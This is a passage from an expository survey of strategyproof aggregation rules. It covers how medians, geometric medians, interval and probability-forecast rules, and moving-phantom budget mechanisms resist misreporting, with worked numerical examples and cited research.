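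If one sender holds all the evidence, the receiver can only follow that sender's advice or ignore it. Dividing the evidence between two senders can help. In an example from the 2026 version, each of two senders has a signal of −1, 0 or 1 with equal probability. The receiver gains the sum of the signals if the proposal is accepted. Each sender gains the sum plus 3, so they want acceptance in every case, and their joint advice would be worthless. The receiver commits to this rule:

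| Sum of the reports | Probability of acceptance |
|---|---|
| −2 or −1 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 |
| 1 or 2 | 1/3 |

A sender with a signal of −1 could lie and report 0. If the other sender's signal is 0, the lie secures acceptance, which is worth 2 to the liar. If the other signal is 1, acceptance is worth 3, and the lie lowers its probability from 1 to 1/3. The gain and the loss are both 2 and equally likely, so the sender has no reason to lie. The other possible lies don't benefit the sender either. The receiver's expected gain is 4/27, compared with zero for ignoring the senders and 12/27 for knowing the truth.

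For a fixed number of senders, the best rule can be complicated and depend on who reported what. But Best and colleagues prove that it approaches a simple rule as the same amount of evidence is divided among more and more senders. The simple rule accepts the proposal if the reported total falls within a middle range and rejects it if the total is low or extremely high. Everybody wants proposals with extremely high totals accepted, but rejecting them is the least harmful way to deter exaggeration, because such totals are rare when senders are honest and relatively much more likely when senders exaggerate.

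The deterrent still leaves the receiver worse off than with full information, however large the group. The result is better in standard models of large electorates because each new voter brings more evidence, and eventually a small fraction of voters is enough to reveal the truth. Here the total evidence is fixed, so each sender holds a smaller share of it as the group grows.

The 2025 version finds that when there are few senders and their bias is moderate, the receiver does best to let them confer and follow their joint recommendation, because punishing agreement would waste too many good proposals. Best and colleagues compare this to a chief executive who collects the division managers' views before presenting a single summary to the board.

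The optimal rule is hard to commit to in practice, because a receiver who sees an extremely favourable total will want to accept the proposal. If senders expect that, the deterrent fails. One solution is an intermediary who collects the reports and passes on only a recommendation. Best and colleagues show that the receiver is then willing to follow the rule, because a recommendation to reject doesn't reveal whether the total was very low or very high.

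Some online platforms may already do something similar. Best and colleagues suggest that Amazon's removal of suspected fake reviews closely resembles deleting a share of the five-star reviews whenever there are too many. Such a policy would remove honest reviews from a seller whose product is excellent, a cost the theory predicts.

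## Aggregating reports with several dimensions

Many decisions involve more than one number. A town choosing a playground site needs two map coordinates, and a legislature may set spending on education and defence at the same time. Each sender then reports a *vector*, an ordered list of numbers. Researchers usually assume that senders have *Euclidean preferences*, meaning they care only about the straight-line distance between the result and their peak.

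The mean extends directly to vectors, and one sender can still move it anywhere by reporting a point far enough away. The median is harder to extend because vectors have no natural order. The *coordinate-wise median* takes the median separately in each dimension. The *geometric median* is the point with the smallest total straight-line distance to all the reports. In one dimension, both are the ordinary median.

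In two dimensions they differ. Suppose family A lives at (0, 0), family B at (10, 10) and family C at (10, 0), and each wants the playground next door. Truthful reports give these results:

| Rule | Result | Distance for A and B | Distance for C | Total distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | (6.7, 3.3) | 7.5 each | 4.7 | 19.6 |
| Coordinate-wise median | (10, 0) | 10 each | 0 | 20 |
| Coordinate-wise median, axes turned by 45° | (5, 5) | 7.1 each | 7.1 | 21.2 |
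| Geometric median | (7.9, 2.1) | 8.2 each | 3.0 | 19.3 |

### What the coordinate-wise median guarantees

Under the coordinate-wise median, no family can gain by lying alone. With the other reports fixed, a family can move the outcome in each dimension anywhere from L to H, as on a line. These ranges form a rectangle with sides parallel to the axes, or a box in higher dimensions. A truthful report gives the value nearest to the family's peak in each dimension. Together, these values give the point of the box nearest to the peak, because the squared distance to the peak is the sum of the squared differences in each dimension. Family A, for example, can only move the playground along the line from (10, 0) to (10, 10), and its truthful report gives (10, 0), the point on that line nearest to its peak.

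The same argument works if senders weight the dimensions differently, for example by treating an error in education spending as twice as serious as one in defence spending. It fails if what a sender wants in one dimension depends on the result in another. Suppose a legislator would like 5 for education and 5 for defence, but mainly wants the total to be 10. If the other reports keep defence at 8, the legislator would prefer about 2 for education, so reporting 5 is no longer best.

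Coalitions can gain by misreporting together, which they can't do on a line. If A and B both report (5, 5), two of the three reports agree in each dimension, so the playground moves to (5, 5). A and B are then each 7.1 from it instead of 10, while C is worse off.

The coordinate-wise median can also differ from every weighted average of the reports. *On the Strategyproofness of the Geometric Median* (El-Mhamdi, Farhadkhani and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of three senders who report (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1). Each coordinate has two zeros, so the median is (0, 0, 0). If the numbers are shares of a budget, no money is spent, although every sender wanted to spend all of it. (The next section covers rules for fixed budgets.) All three senders would gain if they all reported (1/3, 1/3, 1/3), because the distance between the result and what each one wants would fall from 1 to 0.82.

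The geometric median of these reports is (1/3, 1/3, 1/3). A geometric median always stays within the range that the reports span, and it doesn't depend on the choice of axes because it uses only distances.

### Unit pulls and the geometric median

We can picture each sender pulling the result towards their report with one unit of force, however far away the report is. The geometric median is the point where the pulls cancel:

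sum over senders of (report − result) / (distance from report to result) = 0

If the geometric median coincides with a sender's report, that sender's pull can be anything up to one unit, in any direction. The mean has a similar formula but doesn't divide by distance, so a sender's pull grows with distance and a more extreme report always has more effect. Under the geometric median, a minority of senders can't move the result arbitrarily far, even if they collude.

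A sender therefore controls the direction of their pull but not its strength. On a line there are only two directions, and the truthful one is always best. In a plane, a sender may gain by pulling in a direction slightly different from the truthful one.

Suppose one sender reports (0, 0), a second reports a point extremely far to the east, and a third has a peak at (0, 10). At the geometric median, the unit pulls toward the three reports cancel, so they must be 120° apart. The second sender's pull always points due east, so the median must lie on the line that leaves (0, 0) at 60° to the horizontal axis. If the third sender reports truthfully, the median is (2.9, 5), which is 5.8 from their peak. If they report (0, 15), it moves to (4.3, 7.5), which is 5.0 from their peak.

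The *gain factor* is the sender's distance from the result when they tell the truth, divided by their distance from it when they tell the best lie. Here it is about 1.15, the figure El-Mhamdi and colleagues give for a planar example of this kind.

### How large the gain can be

The gain factor has no upper limit in the worst case. El-Mhamdi and colleagues prove this with a crowd of senders whose reports lie almost on one line. A small pull moves the result far along that line, because the crowd's pulls barely change direction as the result moves. The same pull moves the result very little across the line. The outcomes one sender can reach therefore form a long, thin ellipse, and a truthful pull doesn't lead to the point of the ellipse nearest to the sender's peak. The sender can bring the result closer to that peak by reporting a vector closer to the crowd's line.

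Lying helps a sender much only if their peak is in a very precise place, so El-Mhamdi and colleagues think strong incentives to lie are unlikely in practice. But they also suggest, without modelling it, that the problem could reinforce itself. If everyone reports closer to the most polarised dimension, the reports become flatter, which strengthens the incentive to do it again. Eventually the other dimensions might have no effect on the vote.

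They also prove a limit for large populations. It assumes that the other reports come independently from one smooth distribution with at least five dimensions. At the geometric median, the crowd resists a small movement more in some directions than in others. Let Λ (lambda) be the greatest resistance divided by the least. (Formally, these are the largest and smallest eigenvalues of the matrix of second derivatives of the average distance.) As the number of senders grows, the gain factor is very unlikely to exceed this limit by any noticeable amount:

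limit on the gain factor = (1 + Λ) / (2√Λ)

El-Mhamdi and colleagues state the limit in another form and show that it equals this expression in two dimensions. The Kantorovich inequality, a standard result about matrices, gives the same expression in any number of dimensions.

If the distribution looks the same in every direction, Λ is 1 and the limit is 1, so nobody can gain. The limit is 1.25 when Λ is 4, and 2.6 when Λ is 25, but only very stretched distributions produce such values. For a normal distribution in two dimensions, the formula gives a limit of about 1.05 if the spread is four times as large in one dimension as in the other, and about 1.13 if it is ten times as large. In a large group, these factors matter only to senders whose peaks are already very close to the result, because one sender among thousands can hardly move it. For anyone farther away, the truth and the best lie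 leave the result at almost the same distance from their peak.

El-Mhamdi and colleagues drew 500,000 vectors from a two-dimensional normal distribution and added 5,000 strategic senders, about 1 per cent, who all had the same peak. They placed this peak where they expected the senders to gain from lying, then searched a grid of possible reports for the best lie. The gain from lying grew as they stretched the distribution, as the theory predicts. A grid search can miss better lies, so the experiment may underestimate the possible gain. The theorem also doesn't cover two dimensions.

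Senders can gain more if they care most about a polarised dimension. Suppose Λ is 4, and a sender counts errors in the dimension with the least resistance as twice as serious as errors in the other. The effective ratio is then 16, which raises the limit on the gain factor from 1.25 to 2.1.

The *skewed geometric median* is meant to correct for this. The designer applies a fixed stretch to the space, takes the geometric median of the stretched reports, and then reverses the stretch. This can weaken the pulls along a polarised dimension and strengthen them along the others. With the right stretch, the limit falls to 1 and large groups have nothing to gain from lying. But El-Mhamdi and colleagues leave open whether the right stretch always exists and how to compute it. A stretch that works for senders with one set of priorities may also fail for senders with different priorities.

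### Why strategyproof rules need axes

Kim and Roush (1984) showed that in the plane, under Euclidean preferences, every continuous, anonymous and strategyproof rule takes a median with phantoms along each of two perpendicular axes. The designer can choose only the phantoms and the directions of the axes, so every such rule depends on the axes, as the coordinate-wise median does. Peters, van der Stel and Storcken (1992) added that with an odd number of senders, the plain median along each axis is also Pareto efficient. In three or more dimensions, a rule that is anonymous, strategyproof and efficient may not exist.

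Border and Jordan (1983) and Barberà, Gul and Stacchetti (1993) obtained similar results in any number of dimensions, for senders whose preferences in one dimension don't depend on the result in another. Strategyproof rules then split into a separate one-dimensional rule for each original dimension. Their proofs rely on a wider range of preferences, in which two senders with the same peak can weight the dimensions differently. Under Euclidean preferences, all directions count equally, so a proof for them has to derive the axes from the rule itself.

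Jia (2026), in *Strategyproof Aggregation in Euclidean Spaces*, does this for any number of dimensions. The theorem covers rules for three or more senders with these properties:

- The rule is strategyproof and anonymous.
- If everyone reports the same point, that point is the result.
- If every report moves by the same vector, so does the result.
- With the other reports fixed, one sender can't move the result arbitrarily far.

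Every such rule uses a single set of perpendicular axes, sorts the reports along each axis, and picks the one at a fixed rank. The third property excludes phantoms, because they stay where they are when all the reports move. The fourth excludes the lowest and highest ranks. Jia doesn't need to assume continuity, because it follows from strategyproofness and the second property.

The proof starts from the set of outcomes that one sender can reach when the other reports are fixed. Under a strategyproof rule, a truthful report must produce the point in this set nearest to the sender's peak. Jia then reduces the number of senders by two. In the park example, suppose the reports of 20, 30 and 60 are fixed and the other two are free. If one of the free senders reports 30, the median is 30 whatever the other reports. Only 30 has this property, and it is the median of the three fixed reports, so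 the five-sender rule contains a three-sender rule. Jia shows that a similar reduction works in any number of dimensions and that the reachable sets of the smaller rule are boxes with the same axes.

The theorem also helps to show how much strategyproofness can increase the total distance. In the playground example, the coordinate-wise median gives the families a total distance of 20, while the smallest possible total is 19.3. Gravin and Jia proved in 2025 that, in any number of dimensions, the total under the coordinate-wise median is at most √(6√3 − 8), or about 1.55, times the smallest possible total. They also found examples that approach this ratio as the number of dimensions grows. Jia has now proved that no other anonymous strategyproof rule has a better worst-case ratio, for any group of three or more and any number of dimensions. Goel and Hann-Caruthers had already shown this in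 the plane for odd numbers of senders.

Treating senders unequally can help a small group. With four senders and three or more dimensions, counting one sender's report twice in the coordinate-wise median lowers the worst-case ratio from at least 1.49 to 1.41. Jia shows that this advantage disappears as the group grows.

Jia's paper is a preprint, so its proofs may not yet have been peer reviewed. Jia discloses that ChatGPT helped to formalise and check part of the argument, and takes responsibility for the whole argument. A designer choosing between known rules can rely on the older results, because the coordinate-wise median is strategyproof whether or not Jia's theorem holds.

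### Choosing the axes

The coordinate-wise median requires the designer to choose axes, and this choice can greatly affect the outcome. If the three families vote on the horizontal and vertical coordinates, the playground goes at C's home. If they vote instead on the sum and the difference of the coordinates, the sums are 0, 20 and 10, and the differences are 0, 0 and 10. The median sum is 10 and the median difference is 0, so the playground goes at (5, 5).

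Legislatures make a similar choice. Until 1974, the US Congress voted on spending requests one at a time, and the total followed from these votes. Since then, the law has required it to vote on the total first. Gershkov, Moldovanu and Shi (2019), in *Voting on multiple issues*, treat this reform as a 45° rotation of the axes, from two separate budgets to their sum and difference. They assume that each voter's loss grows with the square of the distance between the outcome and the voter's peak, so the mean of the peaks is best for the group. They then look for axes that bring the coordinate-wise median closer to this mean.

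One example has a very large number of voters, whose preferred budgets for the two items are independent and each follow an exponential distribution with a mean of 1. Most voters want small budgets and a few want very large ones.

| Vote on | Result | Loss compared with choosing the mean |
|---|---|---|
| Each budget separately | (0.69, 0.69) | 9 per cent higher |
| The total, then the difference | (0.84, 0.84) | 3 per cent higher |

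Since both budgets have the same distribution, the preferred differences between them are symmetric around zero. Their median therefore equals their mean, and only the vote on the total gives a result different from the ideal. In this example, the total also rises from 1.39 to 1.68. Gershkov and colleagues show that voting on the total first can raise or lower spending, depending on how preferences are distributed, although many people expected the 1974 reform to reduce deficits.

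They also prove that with these axes, the smallest possible loss is at least 88 per cent of the actual loss, or equivalently that the actual loss is at most about 14 per cent higher than the smallest possible. This holds under four conditions:

- The number of voters is very large.
- Voters' positions on the two issues are independent.
- Both positions follow the same distribution.
- The distribution is log-concave, meaning that the logarithm of its density is a concave function. Normal, uniform and exponential distributions all qualify, but distributions with two peaks or very heavy tails do not.

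The median of a log-concave distribution is at most about 0.53 standard deviations from its mean. If each issue has a variance of 1, the smallest possible loss is 2. Voting on the total adds at most 0.53², or about 0.28, and voting on the difference adds nothing. Dividing 2 by 2.28 gives the figure of about 0.88.

Without the log-concave condition, the guarantee falls to two thirds, and for any distribution and any axes it is one half. But it approaches 100 per cent as the number of independent, identically distributed issues grows.

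Voting on the total and the difference isn't always better than voting on each issue separately. Suppose that on each of two independent issues, 40 per cent of voters want 0, 30 per cent want 0.45 and 30 per cent want 1. The mean on each issue is 0.435 and the median is 0.45, so separate votes are almost ideal. The mean total is 0.87, but the median total is 1, so voting on the total and the difference gives a worse result. However, Gershkov and colleagues show that if positions on the two issues are independent, some rotation usually improves on voting on the original issues. It always does so when the median on each issue lies between the mean and the most common position, and differs from the mean on at least one issue.

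After voting on the total, a committee can vote on one of the budgets instead of the difference. The result is the same, but members have to adjust their second vote. If the committee has set the total at 10 and a member's peak is (8, 6), the nearest point with that total is (6, 4). The member should therefore vote for 6 on the first budget in the second round, not 8.

The designer must fix the axes before seeing the reports, because otherwise a sender could lie to influence the axes. Rotation also requires all senders to weight the issues in the same way. Suppose a member with a peak of (8, 6) cares only about the first budget, and the other members' votes will make the two budgets equal. This member wants both to be 8, so they vote for a total of 16 instead of 14. Gershkov and colleagues show how to adjust the rotation if everyone has the same unequal weights. If members' weights differ,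 using the original issues is safer.

### Reports that are intervals

Sometimes the result should be a range, such as the time between the start and end of an event or the speeds that a court considers reasonable. Each sender then reports a lower end and an upper end. The median rule takes the median of the lower ends and the median of the upper ends. The result is always a valid interval, because each sender's lower end is below their upper end.

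Miller (2026), in *The Limits of Tolerance*, considers three reports with the intervals 1 to 6, 2 to 3 and 4 to 5. The median rule gives the interval from 2 to 5, which nobody reported. Majority voting on each point separately would accept 2 to 3 and 4 to 5 but leave a gap between 3 and 4. Miller is mainly interested in legal standards such as defamation, where a gap could make it defamatory to call someone a moderate but not to call them a liberal or a conservative.

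The median rule is one of what Miller calls endpoint rules. Each returns an interval from the p-th lowest of the lower ends to the q-th highest of the upper ends, where p + q is at most one more than the number of senders. With p = q = 1, the interval runs from the lowest lower end to the highest upper end, so it includes everything anybody would accept. Miller proves that endpoint rules are the only rules that are anonymous and strategyproof and that move the result along with the reports when they all move by the same amount.

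*Strategy-proof interval aggregation* (Yu, 2026) doesn't require the rule to move with the reports, so the rule can use phantoms, which are fixed intervals added to the reports. The anonymous strategyproof rules that use only the senders' favourite intervals are then medians of those intervals and n + 1 phantoms. If the number of senders is odd, the plain median rule is the only one that is also efficient, and if it is even, no rule is anonymous, strategyproof and efficient.

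The problem can arise with only two senders. Suppose they want the intervals from 0 to 10 and from 2 to 8, and for each end the rule takes the lower of the two middle reports. The result is the interval from 0 to 8. If the senders have Euclidean preferences over the two ends, they would both prefer the interval from 1 to 9.

These results assume that a sender prefers one interval to another if each of its ends lies between the corresponding ends of their favourite interval and the other interval. Someone who would like a meeting from 10:00 to 17:00 should therefore prefer a meeting from 12:00 to 18:00 over one from 14:00 to 20:00. The assumption fails for someone who mainly wants a short meeting, because their best end time depends on the start time. Coalitions are a problem here too, since Yu shows that every group strategyproof rule either fixes one end of the interval in advance or responds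 to a single sender.

### Reports that are probability distributions

Experts can report a probability for every possible outcome. Suppose three volcanologists forecast the size of an eruption. One is certain that it will be small, another that it will be medium and the third that it will be large, so their reports are (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1). The median for each outcome is 0, which gives the combined report (0, 0, 0). This isn't a probability distribution.

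Because the outcomes are ordered, the median rule can be applied to cumulative probabilities, which are the probabilities that the outcome is at or below each level. *Level-Strategypoof Belief Aggregation and Application to Majority Judgment under Uncertainty* (Laraki and Varloot, 2021) takes this approach. The three experts' probabilities that the eruption is small are 1, 0 and 0, so the median is 0. Their probabilities that it is at most medium are 1, 1 and 0, so the median is 1. The combined forecast is therefore a medium eruption with certainty. Each expert's cumulative probabilities never decrease from one level to the next, so neither do the medians, and the result is always a valid distribution.

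A rule is *level-strategyproof* if no expert can misreport to bring the combined cumulative probability closer to their own at any level. This matters when a decision depends on a threshold, such as evacuating a town if the probability of a large eruption is high enough. The guarantee holds even if the experts don't know the threshold in advance.

Cumulative probabilities also measure disagreement more sensibly. An expert who is certain of a small eruption should see a forecast of a medium one as closer than a forecast of a large one. If we compare the probabilities of each outcome directly, both forecasts are equally far from the expert's. But if we compare cumulative probabilities, the medium forecast differs from the expert's at one level and the large forecast differs at two.

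The guarantee concerns the forecast an expert wants announced, which may differ from what the expert believes. An adviser with a financial interest in a drug may want the announced risk to be low, and can safely ask for that under the rule.

Laraki and Varloot propose two rules. The first, used above, is the middlemost-cumulative rule. If every expert gives an interval of outcomes positive probability, the result does too. But the rule can hide disagreement, as it did when it forecast a medium eruption with certainty. The second, the proportional-cumulative rule, adds evenly spaced phantoms at each level. For the three volcanologists, it gives each size of eruption a probability of one third.

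The proportional rule can also give odd results. Suppose two experts report (0.2, 0.2, 0.6) and (0.6, 0.2, 0.2). Both give a medium eruption a probability of 20 per cent, but the phantom at 0.5 is the median at both the first and second levels, so the combined forecast is (0.5, 0, 0.5), which gives a medium eruption no probability at all. The middlemost rule avoids this by returning one of the two reports unchanged, and which one depends on how the designer breaks ties.

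## Dividing a fixed budget from many proposals

A town that has to divide its money between parks, roads and libraries can ask each resident to propose a complete division. The shares in every proposal add up to 1, and the shares in the result must add up to 1 as well. Suppose three residents submit these proposals:

| | Parks | Roads | Libraries | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Resident A | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 1 |
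| Resident B | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.4 | 1 |
| Resident C | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 1 |
| Mean | 0.40 | 0.23 | 0.37 | 1 |
| Median of each item | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 1.2 |

The means add up to the budget because every proposal does. The medians add up to 20 per cent more than the town has. Medians can also add up to less than the budget, as in the previous section's example, where no money was spent.

Researchers usually assume that a resident's dissatisfaction equals the total absolute difference between the result and their own proposal. If the town chose (0.5, 0.2, 0.3), resident A's dissatisfaction would be 0.1 + 0.1 + 0.2 = 0.4. Freeman, Pennock and colleagues note in *Truthful Aggregation of Budget Proposals* that this measure suits a resident who values every dollar equally across items, up to the amount they proposed for each, and gets nothing from spending beyond that.

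The town can use a median with fixed phantoms when there are only two items, because the first item's share determines the second's. With three or more items, it needs a different rule.

### Rescaled medians can be manipulated

The obvious fix is to divide each median by 1.2, which gives (0.42, 0.25, 0.33). This is 0.30 from what resident B wants. But if B reports (0.55, 0, 0.45), the medians become 0.55, 0.3 and 0.45, which add up to 1.3. Rescaling then gives (0.42, 0.23, 0.35), which is 0.26 from what B wants. B can't lower the median for roads, because A and C both propose 0.3, but B can raise the other two medians so that rescaling takes more away from roads.

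Freeman and colleagues give a similar example in which the town adds evenly spaced phantoms to each item before rescaling. *Settling the Score* (Elkind, Greger and colleagues, 2024) identifies another fault in rescaled medians: a resident can sometimes do better by submitting nothing than by submitting an honest proposal.

### Moving phantoms

Freeman and colleagues adjust the phantoms instead of the medians. Their *moving-phantom mechanism* works as follows for n residents:

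1. Place n + 1 phantoms at 0 for every item. They outnumber the residents, so every median is 0.
2. Raise the phantoms continuously, using the same positions for every item. The medians rise or stay where they are, but never fall.
3. Stop when the medians add up to the budget, and use them as the result.

The version called Independent Markets keeps the phantoms evenly spaced as they rise. For the three residents, it produces these medians:

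| Phantoms | Parks | Roads | Libraries | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.60 |
| 0, 0.15, 0.3, 0.45 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.90 |
| 0, 0.175, 0.35, 0.525 | 0.35 | 0.30 | 0.35 | 1.00 |
| 0, 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.40 | 1.10 |

The phantoms stop in the third row, so the result is (0.35, 0.30, 0.35). For parks, the seven numbers in that row are 0, 0.1, 0.175, 0.35, 0.5, 0.525 and 0.6, and the fourth, 0.35, is a phantom. For roads, the fourth number is the 0.3 that A and C proposed.

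In the general definition, a function f_k(t) gives the position of phantom k at time t, for k from 0 to n. Each function is continuous, never decreases, and runs from 0 at t = 0 to 1 at t = 1. The phantoms stay in order, with phantom 0 the highest. Every median is 0 at t = 0 and 1 at t = 1, so the total starts below the budget and ends above it, and at some time in between it equals the budget. If this happens at several times, they all give the same division, because no median can fall to offset a rise in another. A computer can find such a time by repeatedly halving an interval that contains it.

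### Why no resident gains by lying

The phantoms' final positions here depend on the reports, despite the earlier warning that a phantom must not depend on them. Freeman and colleagues nevertheless prove these mechanisms strategyproof by splitting the effect of a lie into two stages.

In the first stage, the phantoms stay where truthful reporting would put them, and only the resident's proposal changes. Each item's result is then a median with fixed phantoms, so it either stays the same or moves away from what the resident wants. If the results move by D in total, their total distance from what the resident wants grows by exactly D.

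The second stage moves the phantoms until the medians add up to the budget again. The medians that change all move in the same direction, so their total movement equals the gap between their sum and the budget after the first stage. That gap is at most D, and it is smaller if some of the first-stage movements cancelled out. The second stage can therefore bring the result closer to the resident by at most D, which is no more than the first stage moved it away.

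Suppose resident A reports (0.9, 0.1, 0) to get more money for parks:

| | Result | Distance from A's true proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Truthful report | (0.35, 0.30, 0.35) | 0.50 |
| Lie, phantoms held in place | (0.35, 0.175, 0.35) | 0.625 |
| Lie, phantoms moved up | (0.40, 0.20, 0.40) | 0.60 |

The lie does bring more money for parks, but A loses more on the other two items.

The proof assumes that residents judge a budget by adding up its absolute differences from their own proposal. Suppose two residents propose (0.2, 0.6, 0.2) and (0, 0.5, 0.5), and Independent Markets returns (0.2, 0.5, 0.3). If the first resident reports (0.3, 0.5, 0.2) instead, the result becomes (0.25, 0.5, 0.25). The total absolute difference from the resident's true proposal stays at 0.2, but the straight-line distance falls from 0.14 to 0.12. A resident who minds one large error more than two small ones would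 therefore prefer to lie.

Coalitions can gain by misreporting too. If two residents propose (0.8, 0.2, 0) and (0.8, 0, 0.2), Independent Markets returns (0.6, 0.2, 0.2), which is 0.4 from each proposal. If both instead report (0.8, 0.1, 0.1), the rule returns that division, which is 0.2 from each of their original proposals.

### Independent Markets

The formula for Independent Markets is:

f_k(t) = the smaller of (n − k) × t and 1

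The mechanism's main attraction is *proportionality*. If each resident wants to spend the whole budget on a single item, each item's share of the budget equals its share of supporters. Suppose that six of ten residents choose parks, three choose roads and one chooses libraries. With phantoms at 0, 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 1, the medians are 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, which already add up to 1. Freeman and colleagues show that the mechanism also matches the mean when every resident splits the budget equally among the same number of items, such as two each. When there are only two items to fund, the mechanism uses evenly spaced fixed phantoms. They prove that this is the only anonymous, continuous and strategyproof rule for two items that is proportional.

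A voting game in which residents may lie also produces the Independent Markets result. Each resident has one credit per item and may spend all, some or none of it, and the town divides the budget in proportion to the credits spent. Freeman and colleagues prove that every equilibrium of this game gives the same result. In the town's case, A and B each spend a full credit on parks, B and C each spend a full credit on libraries, and A and C each spend about 0.86 on roads. The totals are 2 for parks, 1.71 for roads and 2 for libraries, so their shares of the budget are about 0.35, 0.30 and 0.35. With two items, strategic averaging also produces the Independent Markets result, as an earlier section explained.

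The weakness appears in the example of the two residents who agree on 0.8 for parks. Independent Markets gives parks only 0.6, and both residents would prefer (0.8, 0.1, 0.1). Freeman and colleagues point out that the mechanism can be improved simply by keeping the highest phantom at 1 throughout. Every item's share then lies between the lowest and highest proposals for it, the mechanism stays proportional, and the two residents get (0.8, 0.1, 0.1).

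### The Utilitarian version

The Utilitarian mechanism moves the phantoms from 0 to 1 one at a time:

- f_k(t) = 0 until t = k/(n + 1)
- f_k(t) = (n + 1)t − k until t = (k + 1)/(n + 1)
- f_k(t) = 1 after that

This version minimises the residents' total distance from the result. We can also describe it without phantoms, as a vote on each successive slice of spending. All three residents support the first 0.1 for every item, which uses 0.3 of the budget. Two residents support each further slice up to 0.5 for parks, 0.3 for roads and 0.4 for libraries. Those slices would cost 0.9, but only 0.7 is left, so the mechanism divides the budget as equally as these limits allow. The result is (0.35, 0.30, 0.35), the same as under Independent Markets.

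In this example the mean has the same total distance, 1.4, because it too lies between the lowest and middle proposals for every item. The choice between the rules matters more when residents want extreme divisions. Suppose four of ten residents want the whole budget to go to parks, three to roads and three to libraries. Independent Markets gives parks 0.4 of the budget, and roads and libraries 0.3 each. The Utilitarian mechanism gives parks the whole budget, although six residents want parks to get nothing.

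The Utilitarian rule can also be very sensitive to one resident. If 50 residents want everything for parks, 50 want everything for roads, and one more proposes (0.7, 0.3), the Utilitarian result is (0.7, 0.3). Under Independent Markets, the result is about (0.505, 0.495), and the last resident can't move it by more than one percentage point.

The Utilitarian mechanism is the only moving-phantom mechanism that is Pareto efficient for every number of items. Freeman and colleagues prove that a mechanism loses this property if two phantoms are ever strictly between 0 and 1 at the same time. Their proof uses at least n² items, where n is the number of residents, so it doesn't cover a town of thousands dividing its money among four departments. But Brandt and co-authors later proved that no rule of any kind can be strategyproof, proportional and Pareto efficient when residents judge a budget by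 its total absolute difference from their ideal one.

### The price of proportionality

Cembrano, Freeman and colleagues (2026), in *Social Welfare in Budget Aggregation*, calculated how much welfare a town must give up to be proportional. They measure a resident's welfare by the overlap between the result and the proposal, meaning the money spent on each item up to the amount the resident proposed. The best possible total can exceed the total under a proportional rule by a factor of up to:

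n / (2√n − 1)

A case with nine residents reaches this limit. Three of them want everything for parks, and each of the other six wants everything for a different project. Giving parks the whole budget produces a total welfare of 3. A proportional rule gives parks a third and every other project a ninth, for a total of 3 × 1/3 + 6 × 1/9, or about 1.67. The ratio of the two totals is 1.8, and a similar case with 100 residents gives about 5.3. For m items, the limit is (√m + 1)/2, which is about 1.37 for three items. A town with a short list of departments can therefore lose much less welfare than one that lets every resident name a project.

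Cembrano and colleagues also introduce a mechanism, UtilProp, that never does worse than these limits. It moves the phantoms one at a time, like the Utilitarian version, but phantom k stops at (n − k)/n, so the phantoms end up evenly spaced. It returns the proportional division for the ten residents who split four, three and three, and (0.8, 0.1, 0.1) for the two residents who agree on 0.8 for parks.

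They then compare eight moving-phantom mechanisms, ranking one above another only if its total welfare is at least as high for every possible set of proposals. The Utilitarian mechanism comes first by definition. UtilProp comes first among the proportional ones, and two others, Piecewise Uniform and Ladder, rank above the better-known Independent Markets. A designer who wants proportionality therefore has no welfare reason to choose Independent Markets over UtilProp. But a particular resident may still do better under the lower-ranked rule, because the ranking compares only the residents' total welfare.

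### Distance from the mean

Proportionality restricts the result only when every resident wants a single item. A natural extension is to require that the result always stay close to the mean. It can't always equal the mean, even when every resident divides the money equally among some of the items, because a resident could then gain by misreporting. Freeman and colleagues give an example where residents propose (1, 0, 0), (0.5, 0.5, 0) and (0.5, 0, 0.5). The mean is (0.67, 0.17, 0.17). If the second resident instead reports (0, 1, 0), the mean becomes (0.5, 0.33, 0.17), which halves the distance between the result and that resident's true proposal.

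Caragiannis, Christodoulou and Protopapas (2022), in *Truthful Aggregation of Budget Proposals with Proportionality Guarantees*, studied how close a strategyproof rule can get. They measure the total absolute difference between the result and the mean, which can't exceed 2, and look at the worst case:

- Every strategyproof rule is sometimes at least 0.5 away.
- With two items, evenly spaced phantoms are never more than 0.5 away, so no strategyproof rule has a better guarantee.
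- With m items, every moving-phantom mechanism is sometimes at least 1 − 1/m away.
- With three items, Independent Markets can be 0.69 away, while their Piecewise Uniform mechanism stays within about 0.67.

The worst case for two items can occur with only two residents. If one proposes (0.5, 0.5) and the other (0, 1), the mean is (0.25, 0.75), but Independent Markets returns (0.5, 0.5), which is what the first resident wants.

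The head of a department may care more about that department's money than about the total error. Freeman and Schmidt-Kraepelin (2024), in *Project-Fair and Truthful Mechanisms for Budget Aggregation*, therefore bound the largest gap between any single item's share and the mean share proposed for it. Under their Ladder mechanism, the phantoms rise at the same speed, each starting when the one above it reaches 1/n. With three items, no item gets more than 0.33 below that mean or more than 0.25 above it, and no moving-phantom mechanism can improve on either figure.

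These worst cases are large enough that a designer who wants the mean may find none of the mechanisms satisfactory. But there are other reasonable ideas of a fair division. Cembrano and colleagues propose giving each resident an equal part of the budget and asking whether they would be content with how it is spent. A resident's part may go only to items that receive no more in total than that resident proposed. In the example with two residents, the mean fails this test because it spends 0.75 on roads. The first resident wanted only 0.5 for roads and would rather move some of their half of the budget to parks. The Independent Markets result of (0.5, 0.5) passes. But Cembrano and colleagues show that no strategyproof rule that treats all items alike passes this test for every set of proposals.

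### Budgets in whole units

Some budgets must be divided into whole units, such as professorships allocated among university departments. *Discrete Budget Aggregation* (Schmidt-Kraepelin, Suksompong and Utke, 2025) shows that the Independent Markets rule is no longer strategyproof when its result is rounded by any of several standard methods for turning votes into parliamentary seats. The Utilitarian rule remains strategyproof when its result is rounded by one of these methods, Hamilton's.

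A more general solution is to raise the phantoms in whole units, moving one phantom on one item at a time. The total of the medians then rises by at most one unit per step, so it can't skip past the budget. Schmidt-Kraepelin and colleagues prove that every mechanism of this kind is strategyproof if residents also propose whole units. The designer has to decide which items' phantoms move first, so the rule no longer treats all items alike. No rule could treat both items and residents alike, because if two residents want a single unit to go to different items, one item has to get it.

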